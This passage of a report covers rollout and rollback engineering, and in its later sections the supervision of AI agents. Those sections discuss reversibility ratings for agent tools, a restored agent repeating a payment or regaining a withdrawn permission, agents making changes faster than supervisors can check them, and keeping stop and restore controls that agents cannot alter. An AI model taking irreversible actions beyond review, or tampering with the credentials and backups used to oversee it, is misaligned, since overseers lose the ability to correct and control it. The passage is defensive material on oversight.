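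A staged rollout can also make a fault harder to recognise. Surfing Complexity points out that a change on a few machines produces only a small rise in errors. If engineers miss it, the harm builds up so gradually that by the end of the rollout it is difficult to connect to any one change. Checks may miss the harm altogether if the software appears to work. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, the model returned bad output without an error, or a content filter malfunctioned. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of all incidents in these AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services.

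Staging an upgrade can itself cause a failure, because old and new versions run side by side and exchange messages. Zhang and colleagues found that 43% of the upgrade failures they studied occurred only while both versions were running. In one, a new version of the Cassandra database sent messages that the old version could not read, and the whole cluster stopped working. Reversing or finishing the upgrade would end such a mismatch, but both take time in a large cluster.

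A team can also resume a rollout too soon. According to Google's *Incident Response*, a developer stopped a release of Google Assistant software at 25% of users because it was requesting data 48 times a day instead of once. The pause gave the team time to investigate, and they linked the problem to a known bug. They then asked for more capacity to handle the extra requests and restarted the release without first fixing the problem. The release went on to reach 50% of users.

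Staged rollout works badly for infrastructure that all users share. Facebook's backbone and Rogers' core each carried almost all of the company's traffic, so a fault there could not be confined to a small group of users. For such infrastructure, separate copies, automatic reversal and independent access matter more than the order in which users receive a change.

### Security against recovery

Many of the barriers that delayed engineers were meant to stop attackers. Facebook had made its data centres and routers hard to tamper with, encrypted Windows disks required recovery keys, and Cloudflare's staff had to go through the company's own security products to reach their tools. Removing these barriers would have shortened some outages but made break-ins easier at all times.

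The time that security precautions add to an outage is hard to measure, and no company can count the attacks they discourage. Cloudflare reported that its login system added 21 minutes to the 2023 outage, but Facebook gave no such figure for its physical security.

In a rollback attack, someone who controls a program's storage gives it an old copy of its data, so that a cancelled password might work again or a repaired security hole might reopen. Some cloud systems therefore seal every update so that the program can detect an old copy. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains that these defences usually have no way to represent an authorised rollback. They therefore also block an administrator who wants to undo a faulty release. Android's limit on old versions can create a similar conflict.

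Security and ease of recovery do not always conflict. PocketOS would have been safer and easier to restore if its agent's token had carried fewer permissions and its backups had been in a separate account. UniSuper's backups outside its private cloud protected it from an accidental deletion and would have protected it from many attackers.

Where they do conflict, a company can limit what emergency access allows. An engineer restoring service often needs only to choose one of the last few approved versions, not to change any setting at will. An attacker who stole this limited access could still cause trouble, perhaps by reopening an old security hole, so the system should exclude versions with known dangerous faults. This limit works well for settings and programs, but it helps less when the old version has disappeared and engineers have to build a new one, as at Google in 2019.

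### Undoing changes made by AI

People who let AI agents edit files, databases and access rights often count on being able to reverse mistakes, but permission to use a tool does not show whether its actions can be reversed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) proposed a five-level scale of reversibility and rated 536 tools that agents can use. Their draft ratings disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When an AI-assisted reviewer settled on 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft.

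These disagreements are a good reason for supervisors not to rely on a label, though they do not show which ratings were right. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, code and databases, success depended partly on whether someone had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. Reversing an agent's first edit is simple if the agent made no others, but much harder if 200 later edits depend on it.

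Supervisors also need to consider effects outside the system they can restore. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of an agent publishing a file, where restoring the original on the agent's computer does not withdraw the published version. The paper recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. This uses people's time better than reviewing every action equally, since a mistaken edit to a saved draft is easy to undo and a mistaken payment may be final.

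Rolling back the agent itself can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then develops a fault, so its operator restores its memory from an hour earlier. The agent now has no record of the payment and pays again. A payment system may reject an exact repeat, but the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent tends to write a slightly different request, which looks like a new one. A restored agent can also give someone back a permission that the operator had withdrawn. The remedy is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and have the agent consult it after every restore. Researchers have given this problem little attention, and only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any means of rollback.

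AI agents can also make changes so quickly that the time allowed for undoing them runs out before anyone has checked them. Suppose an agent starts work on Monday and makes one change a minute from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. each day. Its supervisor works the same hours but needs five minutes to check each change. By 1 p.m. on Wednesday, the supervisor has only reached the change made at 1 p.m. on Monday. If deleted data remains recoverable for 48 hours, as at Railway, every later deletion becomes permanent before the supervisor sees it. To prevent this, the company would have to slow the agent down, keep deleted data for longer, or have the supervisor check deletions first.

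*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises operators of self-modifying agents against relying on an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. Operators need a tested rollback procedure that covers the agent's settings, memory and tools, as well as any outside systems it has changed. Before allowing an update, they also need to identify which of its effects they cannot reverse. These precautions are ordinary for database upgrades, and an agent that can alter its own memory should meet at least the same standard.

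A company might want a second AI agent to reverse the mistakes of the first. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that a network's AI-run repair system needed automatic rollbacks in a small percentage of attempts, and that every rollback finished within the set time. The result is hard to weigh because the paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

Tests of longer work are less encouraging. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) cites earlier results in which AI agents repaired up to 78.5% of separate faults. In its own test, a continuous series of overlapping faults, the best score was 41.3 out of 100. The two figures measure different things, and newer models may do better. But real outages often involve several faults at once, and an agent that reverses one change may disrupt the repair of another. Until agents handle overlapping faults reliably, supervisors need to be able to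 stop them and restore the earlier state by hand, using credentials and backups that the agents cannot alter.
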